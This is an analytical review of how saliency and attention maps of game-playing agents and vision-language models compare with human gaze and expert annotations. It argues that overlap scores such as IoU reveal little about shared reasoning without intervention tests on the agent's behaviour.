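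The game scores of these five designs don't fit well with the idea that better players have more human-like maps. Sparse FLS had the highest score in all five games with gaze data, yet its shuffled ROC area was the lowest of the five designs in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, and the second lowest in Enduro and Space Invaders. Its coarse attention grid may explain this, and attention weights don't necessarily show what the agent relies on. These results therefore don't refute the correlation that Guo and colleagues found, but they suggest that it depends on how researchers make the maps and which agents they compare.

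*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides similar evidence without using human data. It follows ten agents for each of four algorithms in Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. At each stage of training, it adds up the relevance on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, over 50 frames and reports the object's share of the total.

Early in training, all the Breakout agents shifted from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved. This is consistent with agents becoming more human-like, since people mostly watch the ball and the paddle. Later, agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, QR-DQN, went back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of the relevance, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and another algorithm, A2C. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C nevertheless all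 reached scores of around 400.

The difference between the maps seems real, because changing the colour of the bricks ruined the DQN and QR-DQN agents' play but did not affect the other two kinds of agent. Three other saliency methods also showed the emphasis on bricks. A QR-DQN agent would therefore presumably match human gaze less well than a PPO agent with the same score.

The same study used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents kept attending to the unrewarded ball and sometimes chose to hit it. Human players who knew the rules would probably learn to ignore it, but the study didn't include any.

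### Do agents attend to more of the screen?

Guo and colleagues report that people attend to fewer regions than agents do. But a gaze map is bound to be narrow, because the eyes can point at only one place at a time. Krauss and Yairi's comparison is fairer because they used one method to infer attention maps from both people's and agents' play.

The maps had to cover an average of 5.2% of the grid for people and 6.6% for agents, across six games, to predict actions almost as well as the best networks could. The gap was widest in Ms. Pac-Man, at 6.6% for people and 11.2% for agents. In Enduro, the maps for people were larger (7.8%, against 6.5% for agents), and in Freeway both maps were at the minimum size of 4%. Agents therefore seem to use somewhat more of the screen than people, but the difference is much smaller than a comparison with gaze suggests.

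The difference in size also affects how to interpret the finding that maps from human play align better with predicted gaze, at 3.26 times chance against 2.49 for agents. A random map scores 1 on this measure whatever its size, but a better-than-random map can score lower if it is larger. Suppose the most looked-at 5% of the grid holds 30% of the gaze and the next 5% holds another 10%. A map of the first part scores 6 (30/5), while a map of both parts scores only 4 (40/10), even though it covers more of the gaze.

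Multiplying average alignment by average size gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the human maps contained about 17% of the predicted gaze and the agents' maps 16%. Because these percentages are similar, much of the difference in alignment may come from the agents' maps being larger. The networks can produce maps of any size, so comparing maps of equal size would settle the question.

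### Board games and hidden information

For chess, Puri and colleagues scaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, then used ROC curves to compare all three methods' maps with experts' marks. SARFA's maps matched the marks best. Its full formula also did better than either of its two halves alone, so both halves seem to be useful.

The height of such a curve depends on whether unhighlighted empty squares count as correct omissions. If a position has 16 unmarked pieces and a map wrongly highlights 3 of them, the false-alarm rate is 19%. Counting the 44 empty squares as well lowers the rate to 5%. Including them would make all three methods look better without changing their order much. A slightly bigger concern is that the puzzles used to compare SARFA with the other methods were also used to compare versions of SARFA's formula, which could give SARFA a small advantage. The curves also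 rank only the methods, not different agents, since Stockfish is the agent throughout.

The evidence for Go and Hex is only qualitative. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) added transformer layers to an AlphaZero-style network and examined the attention weights. One map from a Go position highlights the white stones that will survive to the end of the game, and another highlights territory that neither player has secured. A map from Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, highlights the stones that form Black's winning connection.

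Ju and colleagues show five striking maps, but they had many to choose from. The network has three transformer layers with four attention heads each, and every head produces a separate map for each of the 361 points on the board, which makes 4,332 maps per position. If one map in a thousand resembled some Go concept by accident, each position would supply about four good examples. Ju and colleagues don't count how often a given head highlights the same concept in other positions.

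Their other tests are more informative about what the network has learned. A ladder in Go is a long zigzag chase across the board that is easy for people to follow but hard for AlphaZero-style programs. Ju and colleagues froze the network and trained a small add-on to predict from its internal state whether the stones would escape. The add-on was right 80% of the time, compared with 59% for a network without the transformer layers. This shows that the network contains information about ladders, but not that the information gets there through the attention map in the picture.

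Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reported counts for one attention head in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies over a mostly hidden grid, and the first to capture the enemy's base, called the general, wins. The paper's agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Straka and colleagues wanted to know whether any of its 56 attention heads follow things that a person would consider important. Mostly they don't, and many heads seem to change function when the game changes character, for instance when the armies first meet. But one head appeared to follow the likely position of the enemy general. They checked it over 2,048 games, dividing the board into 64 patches:

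| Stage of the game | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the players meet | 3% | 23% |
| After they meet, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle row is the most impressive result. The last stage is much easier because the agent's input includes the general's position once the agent has seen it. Picking the best of 56 heads can't explain a result this large over so many games. But a random guess is a weak baseline, because the generals always start at least 17 steps apart and the first enemy troops come from a particular direction. A simple rule based on these two facts would also beat 1.6%, perhaps by a lot.

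The numbers compare the head's output with the general's true position, so they show that the head is often right but not whether it is human-like. Strong players surely keep track of the general too, but nobody recorded where they thought it was. Straka and colleagues also say they haven't established whether the head affects the agent's moves.

### Simulated eyes and named regions

At each step, the agent in *CR-Eyes* chooses a game action and one of 25 parts of the screen to look at, and it remembers only the last four parts it saw. In tests on three games with pausing allowed, it scored 619 in Asterix, compared with 620 for non-expert people, 68 in Seaquest, compared with 156, and 8,649 in H.E.R.O., compared with 6,087.

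The paper describes a strong match between the agent's overall gaze pattern and the human one, but the evidence is heatmaps that the reader compares by eye. The match is best early in the game. The agent looks at things in a clearly different order from people. In one Asterix scene, it looks at an empty area in the middle right while the player's character is in the top left corner. People also tend to pause the game in complicated situations, whereas the agent mostly pauses when it is about to lose.

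A heatmap of a whole episode can't reveal such differences because it discards timing. If one player watches the ghost while the other watches the pellet, and they swap halfway through, their heatmaps are identical even though they never look at the same thing at the same moment. The *CR-Eyes* paper warns that saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate this kind of behaviour. The agent and the human players also differ greatly in skill. The people whose gaze the agent should match averaged 135,000 points in Asterix, so some of the mismatch may reflect this gap in skill more than the difference between a program and a person.

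Researchers can test models that process both images and text more directly, by asking them where something is. Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, did this with The Incredible Machine 2, a puzzle game in which players build chain reactions out of balls, ropes and animals. In some tasks, they asked five models to draw a box around an object, such as a candle. In harder tasks, they asked the models to mark the region where a bowling ball would land. The researchers scored each answer by its IoU with the correct box and the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

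GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the best at recognising objects and explaining events, but their boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones. One reason is that they rounded coordinates to the nearest 10 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A rounding shift of 5 units along both axes lowers the IoU of a 30-by-30 box to 0.53, but that of a 200-by-200 box only to 0.91. Two Qwen models drew better boxes but were worse at interpreting events. A low IoU in this test can therefore mean that a model identified the right object but gave its position inaccurately.

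None of the models solved a complete puzzle, and Triebel and colleagues conclude that the models lack human-like problem-solving ability. But the study had no human players for comparison, and all five models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The models also gave the boxes in answer to a question, so the boxes may not match the parts of the image that a model's moves depend on when it plays.

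### The gap where IoU should be

No published study seems to report the IoU between a game agent's internal map and regions that people marked. The studies closest to it each lack one of the ingredients:

| Study | What represents the agent | Reference | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Blur map | Predicted gaze, with recorded gaze as a check | CC and KL, with recall in the check |
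| Nikulin and colleagues | Attention weights | Recorded gaze | NSS, KL, shuffled ROC area |
| Krauss and Yairi | Map inferred from play | Predicted gaze | Alignment score |
| Puri and colleagues | SARFA and two older maps | Experts' marks | ROC curves |
| Straka and colleagues | One attention head | True position of the general | Share of turns with the peak on target |
| Ju and colleagues | Attention weights | Concepts from Go and Hex | None (qualitative) |
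| *CR-Eyes* | Simulated eye movements | Recorded and predicted gaze | None (qualitative) |
| Triebel and colleagues | Boxes the model draws | Correct boxes | IoU and distance |

IoU is more common in research on image classifiers and robots, where outlines of the relevant objects are easier to get. VLA-Trace and CAMAL both use IoU.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures how much human gaze falls on the ten image patches the robot model attends to most. Training the model to follow human gaze raised this share from 19% to 51%. This increase is large but unsurprising, since the training rewarded this kind of agreement.

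Game researchers have probably avoided IoU partly because it requires a second threshold, on the gaze map. *Attention IoU* (2025), a study of image classifiers, removes that requirement with a version of IoU for graded maps. The measure compares the weighted overlap of two maps with their weighted union, and gives 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. It isn't specific to photographs, so it would also work with gaze maps from Atari.

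The graded version isn't needed for chess, because the experts marked whole pieces. Puri and colleagues have published their code and puzzles, along with the pieces a majority of the experts marked, so anyone with Stockfish could compute an IoU for all 100 positions.

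## Testing what a high overlap says about reasoning

Suppose a researcher computes the IoU between SARFA's maps and the experts' marks on the 100 chess puzzles and gets 0.7, far above chance. To conclude that Stockfish reasons as the experts do, the researcher needs three more claims, and each can be false even when all those above it are true:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The maps overlap | Compare the score with simple baselines and with human agreement |
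| The agent's output depends on the region | Change the region, then an equally large region elsewhere, and compare the effects on the agent's actions |
| The agent uses the same features there | Change one feature at a time, such as position, speed or colour, for the agent and for people |
| The agent combines the features as people do | Change several features together and compare the agent's choices with people's, including the mistakes |

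Most comparisons of agents with people cover only the top row. Huber and colleagues tested Atari agents by randomising the agent's parameters and by uncovering pixels in order of importance. These tests address dependence but do not show what the agent does with the pixels it depends on.

SARFA scores chess pieces by removing them, so removing the same pieces again to test whether Stockfish's move depends on them would mostly repeat the calculation. Moving a marked piece to a nearby square, or replacing a knight with a bishop, would be a more independent check. In a related test, Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts had not marked from each puzzle and made the maps again. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.92, both in this test and when they removed a piece that SARFA had not marked. The maps are therefore stable under small changes to the position, but the test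 did not measure the effect on Stockfish's choice of move.

### Two Pong agents that depend on the ball

Suppose two agents play a simplified Pong with only two actions, up and down. Let d be the height of the ball above the centre of the agent's paddle. One agent, the chaser, outputs d for "up" and −d for "down", so it moves towards the ball. The other, the avoider, swaps these outputs, so it moves away.

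If d is 2, the chaser's outputs are 2 and −2 and the avoider's are −2 and 2. If blurring the ball brings each agent's outputs to zero, the squared blur score is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 for both agents. Object masking, which measures the fall in the chosen action's value, gives both 2, and SARFA gives both 0.65. The maps match at every pixel because the avoider's outputs are always the chaser's with the labels swapped, and none of these three methods depends on which label an action has.

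Both agents therefore have the same IoU with human marks and the same correlation with human gaze, although one returns the ball and the other loses nearly every point. Both depend on the ball, so the saliency maps are correct, and a better saliency method of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the agents. An experimenter could tell them apart by moving the ball from above the paddle to below it and watching which way the paddle goes.

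Agents that return the ball can differ in subtler ways. Suppose the top wall is at height 80, and the ball is at height 70, rising by 3 per frame, and will reach the paddle in 10 frames. An agent that follows the ball's current height moves the paddle to 70. An agent that extends the ball's path in a straight line predicts a height of 100 and moves the paddle as high as it can, to 80. A person who anticipates the bounce off the wall moves it to 60.

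Changing the ball's speed but not its height would expose the agent that uses height alone, because its target would stay at 70. Atari agents usually receive several frames at once, so the experimenter has to change the ball's position in the earlier frames too. The other agent uses height and speed, as the person does, and their targets differ only when the test combines height, speed and a nearby wall.

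In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) test which features a model uses by drawing several tangled strings and asking it which endpoint connects to a given starting point. The strings follow identical paths in two versions of the puzzle, but they are all the same colour in one and all different colours in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro traced the string more reliably when the colours differed, which suggests that it followed colour more than the continuity of the line. The study used only one puzzle, so the result is little more than a demonstration, but the design would suit games well because an experimenter can recolour a ghost or a ball without changing how it moves.

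### The case for reading overlap as shared reasoning

Boggust and colleagues describe Shared Interest as a comparison of a program's reasoning with human reasoning. The saliency map represents the program's reasoning and the annotation represents the person's, so a correct answer with a high IoU counts as "human aligned".

There is a decent argument that high overlap shows an agent uses the object humans marked. A program that relies on something in the background will seldom produce maps that fit the annotated object across thousands of varied images. Suppose an agent that uses the ball has high overlap in 80% of frames, while one that uses the displayed score has it in 10%. A frame with high overlap is then eight times as likely if the agent uses the ball, and a few such frames from separate episodes would be nearly conclusive.

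The same argument fails for the chaser and the avoider. Both have high overlap equally often, so even ten thousand frames don't change the odds between them. High overlap can make it unlikely that an agent uses the wrong part of the screen, provided that the maps are faithful, but it can't distinguish between agents that use the right part differently.

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits any faults in the saliency maps, and they expect it to improve as the maps do. They note that annotations usually cover a whole object, whereas a person may recognise a dog from its face alone or need to see the ice rink to recognise a puck. Better maps and richer annotations would fix those problems but still would not distinguish the two Pong agents.

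The same region can evidently support several different answers. In one example, they marked the dog in a photograph labelled "otterhound" and searched for the classes whose saliency maps best matched the marked area. The top three were all dog breeds, but none was otterhound.

In the other example, a researcher used Shared Interest to examine a program that rated the appearance of beers from written reviews. In some reviews the program needed only the word "beautiful", which was inside the passage people had marked as describing appearance, so precision was perfect. The rating was also correct, but the researcher counted these cases as overfitting because a word of general praise shouldn't be enough to tell a beer's appearance from its taste or smell.

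Huber and colleagues similarly object that the chess comparison measures whether the maps coincide with human reasoning, not how faithful the maps are to the agent. This seems right, and even "human reasoning" may overstate what the comparison measures. The experts marked pieces without recording their calculations, so two experts who marked the same rook and bishop may have had different continuations in mind.

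A map can also be changed with little effect on the agent's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary maps while the predictions stayed almost the same. A developer who wanted a program to look human-like could presumably raise its overlap score this way.

### What a low overlap can mean

A low score is just as hard to interpret. The agent may depend on something irrelevant, the map may misrepresent what the agent depends on, or the agent may use something useful that people miss. The human reference can also be wrong. The researcher who studied the beer reviews found some with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which nobody on the original project had noticed.

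The dermatologist who tried Shared Interest saw more than one of these possibilities. The skin-lesion program relied on artefacts in the benign images, which was clearly a fault, but other maps highlighted both the lesion and the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible border, so the dermatologist wondered whether the program was detecting changes too subtle for doctors to see. Nobody tested this, and the program could equally have learned something irrelevant about the skin.

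Two changes to the game help to narrow down the explanation. One alters what people marked and the other alters what the agent's map highlights:

| Altering what people marked | Altering what the map highlights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent's action | No effect | The map is wrong |
| No effect | Changes the agent's action | The agent relies on something else |
| Changes the agent's action | Changes the agent's action | The agent uses both, so the map is incomplete |
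| No effect | No effect | The agent has a backup cue, or the changes were too small |

When the agent does rely on something else, the researcher has to find out whether that is a mistake or a discovery. This is easier in games than in medicine, because the rules of a game determine what can affect the outcome. The displayed score in Breakout has no effect on where the ball goes, so an agent that steers by it has learned a coincidental correlation. An empty square in chess can decide a game, so an agent that depends on one may be using something the annotators overlooked. The cue is more likely to be a discovery if it still helps in positions unlike those in training.

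### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues provide the best-known examples of testing saliency claims by changing the game. They collected 46 claims from 11 of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. All 46 relied on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and only three had further experimental support. Nobody had tested any of the 30 claims based on gradient maps or attention weights.

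The researchers tested those three claims by altering the game or observing further runs. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route, so the researchers added a pellet right beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, an agent liked to shoot from the far left, which worked well against a triangular formation of aliens. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the far left and failed to clear the formation. In Seaquest, further runs confirmed that an agent mostly died from running out of oxygen, as its maps had suggested.

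Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They made gradient, blur-based and object-based maps for agents playing Breakout and Amidar.

Saliency maps of Breakout agents often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, and many people have taken this to mean that the agent has learned to recognise the tunnel and aim the ball at it. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways and found that the highlight faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return.

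They conclude that the highlight depends heavily on the tunnel's location, and their results support this. But they compared only the maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs on one side may have learned to aim only at tunnels there. Testing aiming itself would require counting how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the shift.

In Amidar, the player moves along a network of passages while avoiding enemies, and the agent's maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Because the game unfolds the same way every time, the agent might have used the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

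- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged the results of 50 games for each change, over the first 1,000 steps. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. So the agent depended on the score, and the maps correctly highlighted it. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score, which is the same problem as with the two Pong agents.

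The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object-based saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues describe the correlations as insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but their appendix table lists p-values far below 0.05 for three. The discrepancy barely affects the conclusion, because even 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The p-values are also unreliable, because they seem to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent observations. In addition, the saliency was set to zero after a death, which could itself create a correlation with lost reward.

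The last claim was that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them, since enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer to or further from the player and regenerated the saliency maps. They report that distance had no substantial correlation with saliency and no causal effect on it.

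Their tables show something more interesting. In recorded play, the blur-based maps did give closer enemies higher saliency, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for all five. When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and not significantly different from zero for the other four. The visual impression was therefore accurate for these maps, but distance was probably not the main cause. Enemies may, for example, tend to come close in parts of the board where the agent is sensitive to everything. The object-based maps showed a clear negative correlation in recorded play for only one enemy. (The paper lists −0.298 for another, but the accompanying p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.)

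Atrey and colleagues again did not test the part of the claim about behaviour. A saliency map may highlight an enemy even if the agent does not turn away when the enemy appears next to it.

Huber and colleagues criticise this work for relying on manual inspection both to form the hypotheses and to check them. The criticism is fair about forming the hypotheses, because Atrey and colleagues picked out unusual or interesting behaviour by watching games. It is less fair about the checks, which used average saliency in boxes around the objects. The work covers three claims about two games, too few to show how often saliency claims fail in general, but it does show that plausible claims can fail and how to test them.

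### A procedure for testing a claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in one form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For a Breakout agent the claim might be that the ball is salient, so the agent has learned to predict where the ball will come down, which results in the paddle going there. Their examples suggest the following procedure, with some additions to measure behaviour and compare it with people's:

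1. Write down the claim and a result that would refute it. If the ball moves 10 pixels to the right and keeps its speed and direction, the paddle should stop about 10 pixels further right whenever there is no wall in the way. The claim fails if this happens in fewer than, say, 90% of cases.
2. Save starting positions from many episodes, and don't reuse the ones that suggested the claim.
3. Change the game state and let the game draw the new frames. Painting over pixels can produce screens that could never occur in play, on which the agent's output may mean little.
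4. Make a control change that shouldn't matter if the claim is true, such as altering the displayed score.
5. Run the agent from the original and the changed positions, with the same random numbers, and record its actions over the next few seconds.
6. Make saliency maps for both versions and compare them.
7. Have people play on from the same pairs of positions and compare the changes in their actions with the changes in the agent's.

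The change should affect as little else as possible. Moving an enemy next to the player in Amidar also clears the passage where the enemy was, and the agent may react to that. Atrey and colleagues call such changes "fat-hand" interventions. Mirroring the whole board is often safer because it preserves the relations between objects, but an agent that has only seen one side may still fail on it. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated changes work badly on agents with memory, which may react to the sudden jump between states.

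Actions are usually a better measure than total reward. One wrong turn can end a game of Amidar, so a large fall in reward may reflect a single changed decision. Comparing actions and maps together leads to four main outcomes:

| Behaviour | Map | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes as predicted | Highlight follows the object | The claim survives, and the map was a good guide |
| Changes | Hardly changes | The agent depends on what changed, but the map doesn't show how |
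| Hardly changes | Changes | The map reacts to something with little effect on the action |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The claim is probably false, or the change was too small |

Changing the displayed score in Amidar belongs in the row for tests where the agent's behaviour changes but the map hardly does. We can't assign the shifted Breakout tunnel to a row because nobody measured the agent's behaviour.

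The final comparison between the agent and people requires a score for behaviour, such as the correlation between their changes in response. In Pong, suppose that moving the ball from above the paddle to below it lowers the share of people who press "up" from 95% to 5%. If the chaser's probability of going up also falls by 90 points and the avoider's rises by 90, the correlation with people over many such pairs will be close to 1 for the chaser and close to −1 for the avoider, even though their overlap scores are identical. Even a correlation of 1 would cover only the kinds of change tested, so the pairs should include hard cases, such as bounces, where people and agents are likely to make different mistakes.

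### When overlap and dependence come apart

Three studies from 2026 measured overlap alongside something else, and in each case the two diverged. None involved game agents, so they are mainly useful for suggesting what to check.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training. The other also learned to produce consistent heatmaps when an image was flipped or cropped, without ever seeing the tumours' outlines. They then compared both versions' heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists:

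| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Uncovering important pixels first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting important pixels first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing important regions first (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the radiologists clearly rose, but faithfulness improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. The differences in faithfulness may well be noise, since they are smaller than or similar to the variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues used a single random seed. The safest conclusion is that the heatmaps moved towards the tumours without any clear gain in faithfulness.

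For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, although less than 6% of the heatmap lay inside the tumour. Earlier work had found that a program can distinguish the tumour types in this dataset using parts of the scan outside the tumour. The low overlap may therefore correctly show that the networks used those parts. If so, moving the heatmap onto the tumour would make it a less accurate account of what the networks used, even though it would look more convincing.

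Kumar S and colleagues tested the link between overlap and dependence more directly. They measured how well CLIP, a program that scores how closely a picture fits a description, matched each picture with its description. They added noise to the picture, which lowered the score, and then restored the program's internal activity for one image patch at one layer. The causal contribution of that patch is the share of the lost score that returns:

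Γ = (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

If the clean picture scores 0.30, the noisy one 0.20 and the restored one 0.27, the patch's contribution is 0.7. Kumar S and colleagues compared each patch's contribution with its IoU with a box around the described object. The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples. In five larger models that they ran several times, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and how they damaged the picture.

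IoU is a poor measure of overlap for a single patch, because a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an IoU of only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues highlight a patch with a contribution of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, but that patch may lie wholly inside the object's box. Their stronger examples are influential patches with no overlap, though these are also hard to interpret. The network mixes information between patches, so by the later layers a background patch may carry information about the object. Repeating the analysis with the share of each patch that lies inside the box, instead of IoU, would remove the size problem and show how much of the result remains.

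*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* examined accuracy instead of dependence. It recorded eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures, and used them to train a vision-language model that points to places in the image as it reasons. It measured gaze alignment as how well the model's points predict where people looked, in bits per fixation. One bit means that people's fixations were, on average, twice as likely under the model's map as under a uniform one.

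| Training | Gaze alignment (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning step for every human fixation | 1.04 | 55.9% |
| The same, with fixations from other images | 0.01 | 55.8% |
| Fixations as optional suggestions (GGR) | 0.84 | 65.3% |
| No gaze | 0.71 | 64.2% |
| GGR, then reinforcement learning | 1.15 | 68.8% |
| No gaze, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 68.8% |

The model that followed every fixation was the most similar to people after the initial training, but it was nearly 10 points less accurate than GGR. Giving it fixations from the wrong images removed this similarity without changing its accuracy. It had learned where people look but not how to make much use of what is there. People often look back at something because they have forgotten it. The model copied this habit without having the same memory limits, and its repeated re-examination of places often led to confusion.

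After reinforcement learning, GGR and the model trained without gaze were equally accurate, although GGR's points were closer to human gaze. In their written reasoning, GGR broke problems into parts more often, while the other model spent more effort checking an answer it had already reached. Neither accuracy nor alignment alone would have revealed this difference. Human-like pointing and good performance can still go together, since GGR improved on both during reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data. All of the models remained well short of human agreement, which was 1.97 bits between two halves of the human data.

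### Whether the maps help people

Whether a map helps people is a separate question from whether it is faithful. In Puri and colleagues' puzzle-solving study, the 40 players had Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000 and received 15 puzzles, each either without a map or with one of three kinds:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
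| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method. According to the text, these maps are marginally better than no map because they highlight few pieces. In the table, people solved fewer than half as many puzzles with these maps as with no map, and took about 25 seconds longer per puzzle. Swapped columns for the two older methods wouldn't explain this, because both have lower accuracy than no map. The text could be left over from an earlier version of the results, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell.

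SARFA's advantage over no map is probably real. If every player attempted every puzzle once and the four conditions were equally common, each condition would have about 150 answers, and the 16-point gap would be nearly three standard errors. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because answers from the same player or to the same puzzle are not independent.

The study measures how good a hint the map gives. Highlighting the pieces that make a winning move work shows the player where to search, and a strong player could draw an equally good hint by hand without consulting Stockfish. Adding the experts' marks as a fifth condition would show how much of the benefit comes from hints in general. The results for the older methods show that an unsuitable map can be worse than no map.

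Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether overlap scores predict how much a heatmap helps. They showed 320 members of the public a photograph with an image classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar pictures from the training data.

On everyday photographs, which included many difficult and deliberately altered images, participants were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone. Heatmaps from GradCAM, a common gradient-based method, raised this only to 72.6%, while the similar pictures raised it to 76.1%. On dog breeds, none of the heatmaps helped, and one kind lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. Another heatmap, which marked the most prominent object and ignored the classifier, did about as well as GradCAM on both sets (72.1%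 and 61.7%), so any help from GradCAM did not clearly depend on information about the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether participants were more accurate on images where the heatmap overlapped more with a human-drawn box. For GradCAM on everyday photographs, the correlation between IoU and accuracy was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 on all three measures (IoU, the pointing game and a success rate based on IoU).

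The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than this. Some images had only two participants per heatmap, so per-image accuracy is very noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The analysis also used only images the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right response was always to accept the label. An overlap score might matter more when the classifier is wrong and the heatmap shows what misled it.

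A similar study with games could ask people to predict the agent's next move, with and without its map, in positions where the agent plays well and where it blunders. In the chess puzzles, people who know the right move can usually predict Stockfish's move without understanding Stockfish. Positions with blunders would better test whether people understand the agent, because those who do should expect the bad move.
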